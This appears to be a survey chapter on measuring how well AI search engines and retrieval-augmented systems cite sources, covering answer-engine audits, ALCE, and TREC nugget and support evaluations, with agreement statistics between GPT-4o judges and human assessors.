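On average, about half of sentences had full support, and about three-quarters of citations supported their sentence. These often-quoted averages depend on which engines and queries were tested. YouChat left most of its sentences unsupported, which greatly lowered the average for recall, the share of sentences with full support. The other three engines average 65 percent. Average recall was 63.4 percent on Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3 percent on the Oxford essay questions. NeevaAI also declined to answer 22.7 percent of the queries, while the others answered almost all of them.

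The comparisons between engines are more informative. All four received the same queries at about the same time, and some of the gaps are far too large for a few doubtful labels to explain. But the ranking depends on the measure, with Bing Chat first on precision and third on recall.

Bing Chat also had the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat, which had the worst citations, had the highest. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness, though it comes from just four engines. They attribute this to copying, which can give an engine high precision. Bing Chat, for example, was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. It copied statements about biological evolution from its sources, so the citations supported the text even though the text did not answer the question.

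### Replacing the reader with an entailment model

Paying people to read every citation each time a system changes is expensive. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates both scores and returns to a fixed collection. Systems answer 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and may cite only 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or, for one dataset, from a set of 899 million web passages.

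The judge is an entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Its output φ is 1 if the first text implies the second and 0 if not. For recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a sentence and checks whether φ(joined passages, sentence) = 1. For precision, it looks for irrelevant citations. A citation *c* to a sentence *s* is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

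φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1

Passage *c* can't support the sentence alone, and the other passages can support it without *c*. The remaining citations count as precise if the sentence has full support.

This usually gives the same result as the human rule, but the model can't detect partial support. Suppose the Eiffel Tower sentence cites two pages that give the height and one that gives the year. A human annotator would credit all three. ALCE marks both height pages as irrelevant, because removing either one leaves the sentence supported, and gives a precision of 1/3.

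Gao and colleagues compared the program with human annotators. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision, and the average scores were very close. On one dataset, a ChatGPT system's recall was 74.7 percent according to the annotators and 75.3 percent according to the program. Both sets of scores also ranked the systems in the same order, though this test covered only three systems.

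One of the three optimized for the automatic score by generating four answers to each question and keeping the one with the best automatic recall. On the same dataset, its automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but its human score rose by only 4.6. The extra points came from answers that the entailment model rated higher than people did. Copying also inflates citation scores, since a system that returns the top search result and cites it scores almost perfectly. ALCE guards against this by scoring fluency and correctness separately.

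Anyone can score a new system on ALCE, because the model judges each new pair of sentence and passage. This has made it unusually popular. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on text with citations, found nine studies that had reused it as a benchmark, and only one other benchmark that researchers had used more than once.

Simple entailment models remain competitive with other automatic judges. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues placed first among the submitted entries in a 2026 contest to reproduce a human ranking of report-writing systems from TREC. Their entailment model checked only the first citation for each passage of text. But Kendall's tau between its ranking and the human one was only 0.56, so it put more than a fifth of the pairs of systems in the wrong order.

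### Audits since 2025

Answers have become much longer since 2023. Research agents, which companies sell as "deep research" products, write reports with dozens of citations. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) had two annotators with fact-checking experience examine 20 research sessions, including the agents' steps and about 286 claims per session. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83, but each pass took 25 to 50 hours. Most recent audits therefore have a language model judge the citations and have people check a sample.

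An exception is a study by European public broadcasters in which professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, 2025). The full report by EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31 percent. As in 2023, one product had a large effect on the average. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, and each of the others had them in less than 25 percent. If the answers were divided evenly among the four products, the other three averaged about 17 percent. Sourcing problems also include errors other than lack of support, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it.

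The most detailed work has been in medicine. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a program called SourceCheckup that splits an answer into statements and uses a language model to check each one against the cited sources. They ran it on seven models with 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50 to 90 percent of the answers. In an account of an earlier version, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that the checking model's judgments matched the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

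For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement. If statements lacked support independently of one another, only about 17 percent of five-statement answers would be fully supported. The actual share across all answers was just over half, so the unsupported statements must cluster in certain answers.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and research systems in August 2025, using 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. For each answer, its program builds two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, according to GPT-5. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in the first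 grid that are also marked as support in the second. A statement counts as unsupported only if none of the answer's listed sources supports it, whether or not the statement cites them.

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
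| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

The gap between GPT-5 deep research and the rest is large, but several of the exact figures are doubtful. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 percent in their table of results and 40.3 percent in their text. Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile unless most of its accurate citations belonged to statements that the judging program labeled irrelevant to the question. The program also makes mistakes. On 100 items that people checked, its labels had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs, which the researchers call moderate. The researchers used the program because they could not afford to have people make all of the roughly 80,000 judgments.

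The most recent of these audits, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), covers the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. It examined 3,474 overviews on medical topics, containing 24,060 statements. A model called HallOumi found support for 47.1 percent of the statements that had citations it could check. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated that 56.7 percent were supported, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45.3 to 68.6. The calculation used more than 12,000 statements, so sampling error should be only about a point in either direction. Most of the uncertainty must therefore come from not knowing exactly how often HallOumi is wrong.

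The percentage also depends on which statements it covers. It leaves out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues would have, would reduce the uncorrected figure from 47.1 to 33.4 percent and the corrected one to about 40 percent. The percentage also leaves out statements with at least one unreadable cited page.

Auditors often cannot read a cited page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues dropped about 15 percent of the web addresses in their audit because the page was missing or behind a paywall. If the same share of GPT-5 deep research's citations was unreadable, its accuracy over all its citations could be anywhere from 67 to 82 percent. Some missing pages never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that systems had made up 3 to 13 percent of the addresses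 they cited. If an audit drops these citations, a system scores better by inventing a source than by citing a real page that fails to support the claim.

Even when a source is readable, the judge may not see everything a user would. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) collected 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had linked to YouTube videos and had three language models check them. The judges received each video's transcript, title, description and upload date, so they could not confirm a claim that rested only on the footage.

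### Without a fixed collection

Comparing the 51.5 percent of 2023 with the 47.1 percent of 2026 doesn't show whether citations have improved, because the two figures were measured differently. For the first, people judged whole sentences on mixed topics and counted uncited sentences as failures; for the second, a model judged medical statements, and uncited statements were left out. Results for similar products also vary widely between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarizes an earlier benchmark of 100 research tasks, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's deep research product to 94 percent for Claude with search. In DeepTRACE, the systems in the table above ranged from 31 to 79 percent.

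Repeating an old audit exactly would not solve this, because the web and the engines change. A page that supported a sentence in March may contain something else by June, and the company may have replaced the model. The Reddit questions that were new when Liu and colleagues used them now have years of published answers. Saving a copy of every cited page would let someone else check the original labels, and Liu and colleagues did release theirs, but a later engine will cite pages that nobody saved. If a new engine scores higher than an old one, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from better citing and how much from easier evidence.

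Auditors can still compare engines fairly by testing them together, but they have to repeat the test whenever a new engine appears. They also have to decide how to treat bad sources, since a page can fully support a false claim. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) checks both whether the cited sources support each small unit of an answer and whether those sources are credible. Checking both is unusual, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

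A live audit also can't measure what an answer leaves out. Recall in a test collection falls when a system misses a relevant document, but citation recall covers only the sentences in the answer. An engine that answers every question about the Eiffel Tower with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and cites a page that supports it gets perfect citation recall and precision.

DeepTRACE detects one kind of omission, when an answer to a debate question gives only one side. GPT-5 deep research had the best citations in that audit but still gave one-sided answers more than half the time. *Does the Citation Matter?* goes further by also scoring the overviews against rubrics from physicians. The overviews averaged 54.2 for accuracy, but 39.3 when the score included completeness. Auditors can't measure completeness by reading citations, because someone first has to write down what a good answer should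 contain.

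## Checking answers against lists of required facts

Since 2003, TREC has scored answers against lists of required facts, which it calls nuggets. The assessor judges whether an answer contains a particular fact rather than whether a document is relevant.

### Definition questions in 2003

TREC's early question answering tests used questions with one short answer, which an assessor could mark right or wrong. A question like "Who is Colin Powell?" is harder to mark because a response can be partly right. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees tested a scoring method on 25 such questions and eight runs. For each question, an assessor read all the systems' responses and a definition by the question's author, then wrote a list of nuggets. Each nugget had to be a fact that a response either contained or didn't. The assessor marked a nugget as vital if a good definition had to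 include it, then checked each response for every nugget.

For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the vital nuggets were his acting career, his accident and his treatment. Three other nuggets, including his autobiography and his activism on spinal cord injuries, were not vital. One response called him an actor, described the riding accident that paralyzed him, and added that he had become a spokesman for the cause. It contained two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3. The spokesman remark matched a nugget that wasn't vital, so it didn't affect recall.

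Recall alone would give a perfect score to a system that returned the entire collection. Precision would require a count of all the facts in a response, which assessors found unworkable. Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute. Every nugget in the response, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters. Precision was 1 if the response stayed within its allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by the length. The final score combined precision P and recall R:

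F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision, and the pilot set it to 5. The Reeve response had about 170 characters, under its allowance of 300, so P = 1 and F = (26 × 2/3) / (25 + 2/3) = 0.68.

Two assessors did all this independently for each question. Their rankings of the eight runs differed only in the order of two adjacent runs with nearly equal scores (Kendall's tau of 0.93). The scores differed more, with the best run getting 0.69 from one group of assessors and 0.76 from the other. Relevance judgments had shown the same pattern of stable rankings and unstable scores. Changing β to give length more weight also changed the ranking, moving a terse run from fourth place to first.

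Definition questions were one of three question types in the main task of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track (Voorhees, 2003). NIST pooled the answers from all systems and removed the systems' names (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005), and the assessor wrote the nuggets from this pool and from earlier research on the question. With 50 questions, two runs' scores had to differ by 0.1 before NIST could be 95 percent confident that the difference was real, and relatively few pairs of runs differed by that much.

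Assessors still had to search every answer by hand. POURPRE, a program by Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), automated this step by counting the words an answer shared with each nugget. But an answer can state a fact without using any of the nugget's words, and programs could not reliably detect such paraphrases until large language models arrived.

### AutoNuggetizer, step by step

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, brought the method back for TREC's 2024 RAG track. Participants' systems used a collection of 113 million passages to answer 301 questions from Bing's search logs, in at most 400 words each. The organizers chose questions that call for several facts, such as "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade".

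The program AutoNuggetizer starts with the pool of passages that search systems found for a question. A NIST assessor or UMBRELA, a language model with a grading prompt, grades the passages for relevance. GPT-4o then reads every passage graded at least "related" to the question and keeps a list of nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long. It can revise the list as it reads, but it must list the most important nuggets first and keep no more than 30.

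Next, GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the top 20. An okay nugget is worth having but not essential. Finally, GPT-4o reads an answer and decides whether each nugget is fully present, partly present or absent. In the prompt, these labels are "support", "partial_support" and "not_support", but GPT-4o compares each nugget only with the answer, not with the cited sources.

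The main score, called strict vital, is a simple fraction:

V_strict = vital nuggets fully present in the answer / all vital nuggets

A partly present nugget scores zero, and "okay" nuggets are excluded from the score. A run's score is its average over all topics. The score has no length penalty because the 400-word limit prevents a system from including everything.

Here are five of the nuggets for the question about African rulers, with GPT-4o's labels for one answer:

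| Nugget | Grade | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Fully |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partly |

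Two of the four vital nuggets are fully present, so the strict vital score on these five nuggets is 0.5. The label for the firearms nugget is debatable. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) prints the whole answer, which mentions guns among the goods the rulers received and later states that the rulers exchanged captives for weapons. An assessor could reasonably label the firearms nugget fully present, which would raise the score to 0.75.

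The full list has 15 nuggets, nine of them vital. One of the others is that rulers "captured slaves from raids and wars", which is almost the same as the second nugget in the table. An answer could therefore gain or lose credit twice for one fact, depending on whether it describes these wars.

### Agreement with human assessors

The teams submitted 146 runs that contained answers, and NIST had the staff to judge 45 of them on 56 topics. For 36 topics, the assessors received 30 automatic nuggets and edited them, which took about an hour per topic. For the other 20, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours. The assessor who prepared a list then checked every answer for its nuggets, without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

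Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 runs twice, once by these human scores and once by fully automatic scores, for which UMBRELA graded the passages and GPT-4o did everything else. The table shows Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

| Human condition | Topics | Tau, vital nuggets | Tau, all nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited nuggets, human assignment | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited nuggets, human assignment (subset) | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
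| Manual nuggets, human assignment | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

On vital nuggets, the automatic scores ranked about 6 in 100 pairs of runs in the opposite order from the assessors' scores when assessors had edited the lists, and about 14 in 100 when they had written their own. The second row shows that the smaller number of topics explains part of the difference. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that assessors who started from an automatic list may have stayed close to it. If so, the higher agreement figures are partly a result of comparing AutoNuggetizer's output with edited versions of its own drafts, and 0.727 is the better estimate of its agreement with people working independently, though it comes from few topics.

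Agreement on single topics was much lower. When Pradeep and colleagues calculated tau separately for each topic and averaged the results, they got between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the condition and the score. The answer about African rulers helps to explain why. Among five sample nuggets from the assessor's edited list, the only vital one is that the rulers sold slaves to European traders. The answer contains it, so it would score 1 on that sample, compared with 0.5 on the automatic sample above. Such differences average out over dozens of topics, but they make the score a poor guide to what went wrong in a particular answer.

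People and the program agree more when people write or edit the nuggets and GPT-4o only checks the answers. With edited lists, the average tau per topic rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Automating the checking also saves the most labor, because each topic's list is written only once, while every run adds another answer to check.

Even with the same nuggets, however, GPT-4o gave lower strict scores than the assessors did. On the edited lists, assessors marked 35.6 percent of nuggets as fully present, and GPT-4o marked 27.2 percent. GPT-4o chose "partly" almost three times as often as the assessors, and the strict score gives no credit for partly present nuggets. No two assessors checked the same answers, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o differed from the assessors more than they would have differed from each other.

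*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, with requests several sentences long. One request covers the effects of sports on society as well as athletes' pay, equipment and training. Four language models proposed nuggets, GPT-4.1 merged their lists and checked the answers, and assessors covered 22 topics. The paper compares three partly or fully automatic settings with one in which assessors graded the passages, edited the nuggets and checked the answers.

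Agreement on the strict vital score was weakest when models both graded the passages and wrote the nuggets, better when assessors graded the passages, and best when models only checked the answers. The benefit of human involvement seems to show up mainly in the scores for single topics. Twenty runs have published scores in every setting, giving 190 pairs. Based on those scores, which are given to two decimals, full automation reversed the order of 15 pairs, automatic checking alone reversed 14, and human grades with automatic nuggets reversed 19.

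This time, GPT-4.1 gave all 20 runs higher scores than the assessors did using the same edited nuggets, averaging 0.34 compared with their 0.25. In 2024, GPT-4o had scored more strictly than the assessors. The models, prompts and topics all changed between the two years, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Even so, a strict vital score can't be read as the share of facts that a person would find in the answer.

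The track also reported a less strict measure, which divides each request into parts and counts a part as covered if the answer fully contains at least one nugget about it. The best run in the fully manual setting covered 70 percent of the parts but 39 percent of the vital nuggets.

### Reusing the list

A nugget can be reused to check new answers because it is tied to a topic, while a support judgment is tied to one system's sentence. Suppose the list for the Eiffel Tower question contains the nugget "330 meters tall with antennas". If a later system writes "Counting its antennas, the tower reaches 330 meters", an assessor or a model can check that sentence against the same nugget.

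This makes the list reusable, but someone still has to check each new answer against it because the labels for old answers don't carry over. For the 56 topics of 2024, assessors spent roughly 86 hours preparing lists that contain about 780 nuggets in total. Scoring another run means checking its 56 answers for those nuggets. A model can do that cheaply, which makes combining human lists with automatic checking attractive for testing future systems.

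Gaps in the pool also affect nugget lists less than they affect relevance judgments. A later system that finds a listed fact in an unjudged document still gets full credit for it. Facts often appear in many documents, and a fact can be listed if just one of those documents was in the pool.

The list fails when a later system finds a fact that isn't on it, because the fact uses up some of the 400 words but adds nothing to the score, however important it is. The answer about African rulers is a small example. It mentions people who refused to cooperate with the slave trade, but none of the 15 automatic nuggets does. A passage in the pool describes merchants finding new routes to avoid rulers who refused, but the NIST assessor graded it irrelevant, so no nugget in the assessors' lists could have come from it either.

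Later systems may well search more thoroughly than the ones that built the pool, and missing nuggets would then lower their scores the most. The organizers could add the new facts to the list, but adding vital nuggets changes the denominator of the score, so they would also have to recheck all the old answers. A version of Zobel's removal test could measure the problem by removing the passages that only one team found, rebuilding the nugget lists without them, and checking whether that team's answers score lower relative to other teams' answers. Pradeep and colleagues report no such test, so it is unknown how fair the 2024 lists would be to a very different system.

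### Nuggets as questions and answers

Language models can also write nuggets in a form that avoids some duplicates. In *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each nugget is a question with a set of acceptable answers. If one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty in feet and another in meters, both figures become answers to the same question, and a system earns credit for the fact only once.

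Their program first has a language model summarize each document and write one to six question-answer pairs from the summary. It then merges questions that mean the same thing, removes implausible answers, and keeps the 20 best questions for each topic, based on 19 criteria such as clarity, relevance and fit with the reader's background. A small statistical model, trained on nuggets written by people, sets the weight of each criterion.

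Li and colleagues tested the lists on 59 runs from RAGTIME, a 2025 TREC track on writing reports from news in several languages. When the same program checked the reports against the automatic and human nuggets, the two rankings of the runs were fairly similar, with a tau of 0.734. The final selection mattered, since twenty nuggets picked at random from the same candidates reached only 0.591. The ones that occurred most often in the documents did even worse, at 0.541, so frequency is apparently a poor sign of what a reader needs.

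Agreement with fully human scores was much weaker. Automatic nuggets with automatic checking had a tau of 0.505, so about a quarter of the pairs of runs changed order. Using human nuggets with automatic checking raised tau only to 0.578. Most of the disagreement therefore came from checking the reports, and replacing the human nuggets added little. Results were similar on an earlier track called NeuCLIR, with taus of 0.586 and 0.630. A model that checks answers well in one track may do much worse in another. The model that writes the nuggets also matters. Lists from Llama agreed far less with the human ones, partly because some systems had used the same model in a similar way to write their reports.

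The lists can rank systems similarly even when they contain different facts. For a topic about the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues matched ten human questions with their closest automatic counterparts and found only two clear matches. The assessors asked how heavy the meteorite was and what its sugars indicate about the origin of life, while the automatic questions covered how many dust particles researchers had extracted and how they had detected the sugars. Both lists are reasonable, and a good report will tend to do well on either. But with so little overlap, a missing nugget doesn't prove that a report on that topic is incomplete.

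### Predicting coverage from retrieval

Every new answer needs checking, but judgments about which nuggets a document contains can be reused, like relevance judgments. Scoring the retrieved documents and using the scores to predict how complete the answer will be would therefore take less work. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested this idea with 15 combinations of search methods and four ways of generating an answer, using topics from the 2024 RAG and NeuCLIR tracks.

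They compared ordinary relevance scores with measures of how many different nuggets, or required facts, the retrieved documents cover. One of these measures, α-nDCG, gives a document credit for each nugget it contains, but reduces that credit if a higher-ranked document already contained the same nugget. Suppose the top two documents both give the height of the Eiffel Tower. An ordinary relevance score gives the second document full credit, while α-nDCG gives it less because it repeats the height.

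On individual topics, better coverage in retrieval was associated with better coverage in the answer. The correlations between α-nDCG and the share of nuggets in the answer ranged from 0.26 to 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Ordinary relevance barely predicted answer coverage for NeuCLIR's detailed report requests, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.14. The correlations were higher for the RAG track's shorter questions, at 0.29 to 0.35, perhaps because one good document can often answer them.

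The link was often stronger when Samuel and colleagues averaged over topics to compare whole systems. For the simplest generator, which searched once and then wrote, the correlation with α-nDCG was 0.81 on NeuCLIR and 0.69 on the RAG track. For one that searched repeatedly and looked for gaps in its own draft, the correlation was 0.29. Such a system can make up for weak search results by searching again, so the quality of a single search is a weaker predictor of the quality of its answer. Research agents work in much the same way, so this shortcut is less useful for them.

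At this level, the advantage over ordinary relevance was also less consistent. Relevance scores predicted answer coverage slightly better than α-nDCG did for all three generators tested on the RAG track. Each correlation uses only 15 search combinations, one of which had an answer coverage of 0.26 while the other 14 were between 0.51 and 0.62, so small differences between measures mean little.

Samuel and colleagues also had to use a Llama model to work out which documents contained which of the 2024 RAG track's nuggets, because nobody had recorded this. Models from the same family wrote the answers. In a separate test on articles written from videos, the correlation with coverage was negative. The topics were major news events from 2015 to 2023, and the researchers think the model wrote much of the text from memory. Retrieval can predict what an answer contains only if the system uses what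 it retrieves.

### Credit without a source

The 2024 nugget score also doesn't measure whether the cited passages support the answer. Systems had to cite passages for their sentences, but neither GPT-4o nor the assessors used the citations when they looked for nuggets. A system could get a perfect score even if it answered from memory and cited random passages.

False statements don't lower the nugget score either, unless they displace a nugget. According to the answer about African rulers, "rulers and merchants" opened new trade routes to avoid those who refused to cooperate. The similar passage in the pool mentions only merchants. If the answer cited that passage, the source would not fully support the sentence, but the nugget score would be the same.

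Some later evaluations count a nugget only if the answer cites a suitable source for it. The RAG track instead scored support separately, and in 2025 some runs did much better on one score than the other. The run uema2lab_base ranked ninth of the 20 runs with fully manual nugget scores, at 0.27, but its citations scored 0.07 for support on a scale from 0 to 1. The run with the lowest nugget score of the 20, at 0.06, had the highest support score of all the runs that assessors checked, at 0.84.

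## Support judgments in the TREC RAG track, 2024 and 2025

Nugget scores don't depend on citations, so the RAG track's organizers ran a separate evaluation of support. In 2024, NIST's assessors judged whether sentences from the submitted answers were supported by the passages they cited. GPT-4o labeled the same pairs of sentences and passages. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sets of about 11,000 labels. It is the main evidence on how far people and language models agree about support, and on whether their disagreements change the ranking of systems.

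### One passage per sentence

The evaluation covered 45 runs on 36 topics. Systems had to divide their answers into sentences and could cite up to 20 passages for each. A passage was a window of ten sentences from a web page, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. Judging every citation would have multiplied the work by as much as 20, so to cover more topics, the organizers had the assessors and GPT-4o judge only the first passage cited for each sentence. Even so, each topic required about 300 labels.

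The judges graded each pair of sentence and passage as full, partial or no support. If the passage supported any part of the sentence, the grade was at least "partial support". GPT-4o's instructions suggested using the "according to" test that Rashkin and colleagues had proposed for attribution. GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time, and returned a label without an explanation.

The track turned the grades into two scores. Full support is worth 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. If S is the sum of these values over an answer's sentences, then:

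weighted precision = S / number of sentences with a citation

weighted recall = S / number of sentences

Thakur and colleagues give the example of an answer with three sentences. The passage cited for the first partially supports it, the passage cited for the second fully supports it, and the third has no citation. S is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so weighted precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and weighted recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The two scores are identical when a system cites something for every sentence, but can differ a lot when it doesn't. The run ldilab_gpt_4o had the fifth-highest precision, at 0.70, but its recall of 0.45 put it in the middle of the ranking.

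Under the first-citation rule, the assessor sees only the first page a sentence cites, so the scores penalize systems that combine sources within a sentence. The earlier sentence about the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date, which cites one page for each fact, gets 0.5 in the RAG track but would have received full credit in Liu and colleagues' audit of answer engines. The rule also lets a system add 19 irrelevant passages after a good first one without lowering its score, even though Thakur and colleagues describe precision as a penalty for overcitation.

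### How often GPT-4o and the assessors agreed

For 22 of the topics, assessors labeled the pairs from scratch, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The table shows the percentage distribution of the 6,742 pairs. The figures come from a shorter conference version of the study, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
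|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: none** | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| **Assessor: partial** | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| **Assessor: full** | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 |

The assessor and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56 percent of the pairs (13.7 + 11.9 + 30.4). Most of the disagreements were by one grade. GPT-4o gave the higher grade for 31 percent of all pairs and the lower grade for 13 percent. In the largest group of disagreements, the assessor found no support and GPT-4o found some.

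GPT-4o missed most of the citations that assessors rejected. Of the pairs that assessors labeled "no support", it gave 39 percent the same label and labeled 17 percent fully supported. When it chose "no support", assessors agreed 76 percent of the time. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to collect examples of bad citations, but not to count how many there are.

Thakur and colleagues did not publish a kappa for the full set of labels, but their label counts are enough to calculate one. Assessors chose full, partial and no support for 40.8, 24.5 and 34.7 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4o chose them for 46.1, 35.9 and 18.0 percent. Two judges handing out labels at random at those rates would agree on this share of the pairs:

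pₑ = 0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 = 0.339

Kappa is then (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.33, so the judges achieved about a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

The middle grade, partial support, is part of the difficulty. Combining it with no support gives a kappa of 0.47 from the same table, close to the 0.44 between two assessors judging relevance at TREC-4. Combining it with full support instead gives 0.37. The judges therefore agreed more on whether a passage fully supports a sentence than on whether it supports any part of it.

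One published example shows why partial support is hard to distinguish from no support. For the topic "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships", an answer stated that Swift had become less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source who calls her "way less naive" after a breakup, but doesn't mention her later choices. The assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o seems right by the track's definitions, since the passage supports part of the sentence. But a reader who wanted evidence for the main claim would sympathize with the assessor.

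The assessors and GPT-4o agreed far more on the ranking of runs than on the labels. Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.884 for weighted precision and 0.892 for weighted recall, which means that they ordered about 6 in 100 pairs of runs differently. When Thakur and colleagues compared single answers, treating each combination of run and topic as a separate item, tau was only 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall.

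The published tau of 0.884 also seems to leave out one run, webis-manual. The run scores reproduce that figure only without this run, and including it would lower tau to about 0.84. Webis-manual scored about 0.1 with the assessors and 0.70 with GPT-4o. Its answers average fewer than two sentences in the assessors' results and 14 in GPT-4o's, so most of its sentences apparently never received a human label. Leaving it out is sensible because the difference in scores reflects missing labels rather than a disagreement about support.

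### When assessors saw GPT-4o's label

For the other 14 topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's label next to each pair and could keep or change it. The table compares the two conditions, with kappas calculated from the published counts, as above.

| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support", assessors | 34.7% | 30.7% |
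| "No support", GPT-4o | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| Tau, weighted precision | 0.884 | 0.792 |
| Tau, weighted recall | 0.892 | 0.822 |

Assessors agreed with GPT-4o 16 percentage points more often when they could see its label. If the two sets of topics were equally difficult, assessors adopted GPT-4o's label in about 37 percent of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen a different one. No assessor judged the same pairs under both conditions, so some of the increase could come from easier topics. But GPT-4o's labels were distributed similarly in the two sets, which suggests that the topics did not differ greatly.

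When assessors could see GPT-4o's label, the share of pairs in which they found no support and GPT-4o found partial support fell from 15.1 to 8.5 percent, but the share in which they found no support and GPT-4o found full support stayed at around 6 percent. Thakur and colleagues conclude that assessors tended to go along with the model unless it had made an obvious mistake. The label may have helped them notice evidence they would have missed, or it may have discouraged them from thinking about borderline cases. The figures are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the 72 percent agreement was not independent, and a study that validates a model against people who have seen its output will overstate how well the model does.

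The rankings agreed less in this condition, even though the labels agreed more. GPT-4o's labels placed one run, ldilab_gpt_4o, fourth, while the assessors' labels placed it 18th. The smaller number of topics probably explains much of the drop in tau, since each run's score is averaged over fewer answers. But label agreement can rise while ranking agreement falls, so neither can be used as a substitute for the other.

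*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit in showing assessors a model's labels, in this case for relevance judgments from the same track. Showing the labels did not appear to bring the ranking of runs any closer to the one from fully manual judging. Here too, people were stricter than the model.

### A third opinion on the disagreements

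When an assessor and GPT-4o disagree, either could be wrong. Thakur and colleagues therefore drew about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 pairs in all, and had another person judge them from scratch. They also had a second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, judge the pairs using GPT-4o's prompt.

The third person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors. On the topics that assessors had labeled from scratch, this person chose GPT-4o's label for 51 percent of the pairs, the assessor's for 31 percent, and the grade that neither had given for the remaining 18 percent. On the other topics, the third person chose GPT-4o's label for 52 percent and the assessor's for 37 percent. The third person's kappa on the from-scratch topics was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors.

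The sample contained only pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. It left out the 56 percent on which they had agreed, many of which were presumably clear cases that the third person would have labeled the same way. The kappas therefore don't describe agreement in the collection as a whole, and the −0.03 between two people doesn't show that human judgments of support are worthless.

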